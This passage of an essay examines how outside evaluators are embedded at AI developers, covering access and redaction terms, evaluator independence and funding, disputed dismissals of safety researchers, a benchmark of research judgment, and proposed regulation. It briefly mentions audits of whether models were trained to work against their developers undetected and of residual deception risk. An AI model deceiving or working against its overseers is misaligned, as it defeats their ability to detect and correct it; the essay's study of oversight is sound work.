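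In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They first assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included about fifteen staff interviews. That is roughly half a year's work for one person.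 The team was small for such a large company, but its work went far beyond a single interview.

The terms of these reviews have changed a good deal in a year:

| Review | What the reviewers could see | What the company could keep from the public |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's pilot report, October 2025 | The full report, some internal material, one interview | Confidential information, after checking the text |
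| METR on misalignment in Anthropic's August report, October 2026 | The internal version of the report | Any part of the review, or all of it |
| METR on AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data and staff, with access like an employee's | Any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had removed something |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, training data, records and researchers | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable |

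Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic had the power to veto their work but did not use it. Even an unused veto can affect what a reviewer writes, and if Anthropic had blocked the review, the public might never have known it existed.

The November terms are better, but their first test was awkward. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster, which is a fair concern if faster AI development is dangerous. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the important gaps, so readers know that they have to trust METR's judgment.

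In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk had been low but disagreed with Anthropic about an early warning threshold, which METR thought the company's models had plausibly crossed.

OpenAI made its own agreements on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise, because each evaluator gets only the access its assessment needs. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for working against their developers and whether anyone would notice if the models did.

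Goodfire will use its own interpretability tools to analyse OpenAI's models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. This is a sensible use of its expertise, but it shows how easily a method's proponents can end up judging the method. If Goodfire finds nothing wrong with a model, somebody else should decide how reassuring that is.

### Reviewers who depend on the company

Some critics think these arrangements are too weak to count as oversight. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few people and Anthropic could take away whatever authority it has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, but those supervisors get their powers from the law, so a bank that dislikes their findings can't ask them to leave.

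Gyges also doubts that METR is independent enough. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside.

Anthropic's financial ties to one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, are a problem. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR took no payment for its assessment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models. But Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, according to *Anthropic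 is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Anthropic agrees that the money for embedded evaluation should come from a shared pool or from governments, and says it is paying because neither source exists yet. The Gujarat experiment suggests that creating one of these sources should be a priority. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

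Financial dependence is easier to fix than social ties, because the people who understand advanced AI well enough to assess it mostly know one another. Many also share the same ideas about which dangers matter. Replacing them with outsiders would remove the social ties but lose much of the expertise. Using several evaluators with different backgrounds is probably better, if at least one is free to question the list of dangers as well as the tests.

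#### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators inside a company also depend on employees to talk to them candidly. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", the Associated Press reported.

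The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak says that the job was to talk to METR and that the company objected to how Korbak did so. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right. A company that lets evaluators see its secrets needs rules about what employees may pass on, and employees can break them with good intentions. But whichever account is true, other employees may become more careful about what they tell an evaluator. A written agreement on what staff may discuss, with someone outside the company to settle disputes, would protect both sides.

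OpenAI's terms, by contrast, bar Apollo from publishing what it learns in conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule guards against an employee's honest mistake, but the company's official answer can also be wrong, as Anthropic's first answer about training pressure was.

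### How well can anyone judge safety research?

Independent reviewers are little use if they cannot tell good safety research from bad. In August 2026 Hasan Baig, Hailey Joren and Joe Benton published TASTE, a test in which AI models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Experts had labelled the better proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig, Joren and Benton estimated that humans would agree 77% of the time.

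So a developer cannot yet hand this kind of judgment to an AI model, and a single human reviewer is not very reliable either. Suppose a reviewer picks the better proposal 77% of the time. A majority of three such reviewers would be right 87% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but still only 77% of the time if they shared all the same assumptions.

Even these figures may overstate how well reviewers perform, because the labels are also opinions. Experts can agree with one another and be wrong, as the cardiologists were about irregular heartbeats.

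Judging a release should be somewhat easier than judging a proposal, because a reviewer can ask for measurements. Reviewers don't need good research taste to count how many of 32 planted problems an audit found, but they need it more for questions such as whether the planted problems resemble real ones. A company should seek several opinions on those questions.

### Making review compulsory

The most ambitious plan for changing the terms of review comes from Amodei, whose own company is under review. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improving AI, and measures to control the overall pace of development. A law could give evaluators a right to be in the building that the company can't withdraw, which they now lack.

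Such a law may be possible from January, when Democrats take control of Congress, but *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) notes that President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the company it was supposed to control. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had raised a related objection to the September essay, arguing that even if Amodei's concern was genuine, he should not be the one to set the pace, because Anthropic was ahead in the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

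That objection is a good reason for legislators to write the details themselves, but not a reason to reject evaluators whom companies cannot dismiss. Without such a law, the companies keep the final decision. Amodei writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The commitment may be sincere, but it depends on the judgment of people who have spent years trying to show that AI can be built safely.

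### Who should do what

Ana's company could divide the work to use everything she knows about her detector without letting her decide what a clean result means. Her team would hand over its full records, including failed runs, and list every weakness it knows about. It would also run the detector, since nobody else can run it as well. Another team would plant the problems in some copies of the model without telling her which ones, much as a drug company's staff don't know which patients in a blind trial are getting the drug.

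An outside reviewer would then write the risk estimate. Ana could correct factual errors and attach a written disagreement, but she could not edit the estimate or withhold it. The company could remove genuine secrets from the published version, and the reviewer could say what kind of evidence was missing and how much the conclusion depended on it. The reviewer's fee would come from a fund that all developers pay into, and the company would not choose the reviewer.

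A board committee whose members do not gain from an early launch would decide whether to release a model. Experience in medicine suggests that reviewers can be effective without a veto, provided there is a penalty for ignoring them. The committee would therefore have to publish the reviewer's advice, and its own reasons for rejecting it, before releasing a model against that advice. This may not be enough for the most dangerous models, because bad publicity after a catastrophe comes too late, so a regulator should have the power to stop their release.

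This arrangement would delay some safe models, and a reviewer who gets blamed for disasters but gets no credit for useful products may be too cautious. If Ana puts the remaining risk from deception at 1% and the reviewer puts it at 3%, Ana may be right. She can try to change the reviewer's mind with evidence, such as results from a new set of planted problems. If the reviewer still disagrees, the committee should use the 3% estimate.
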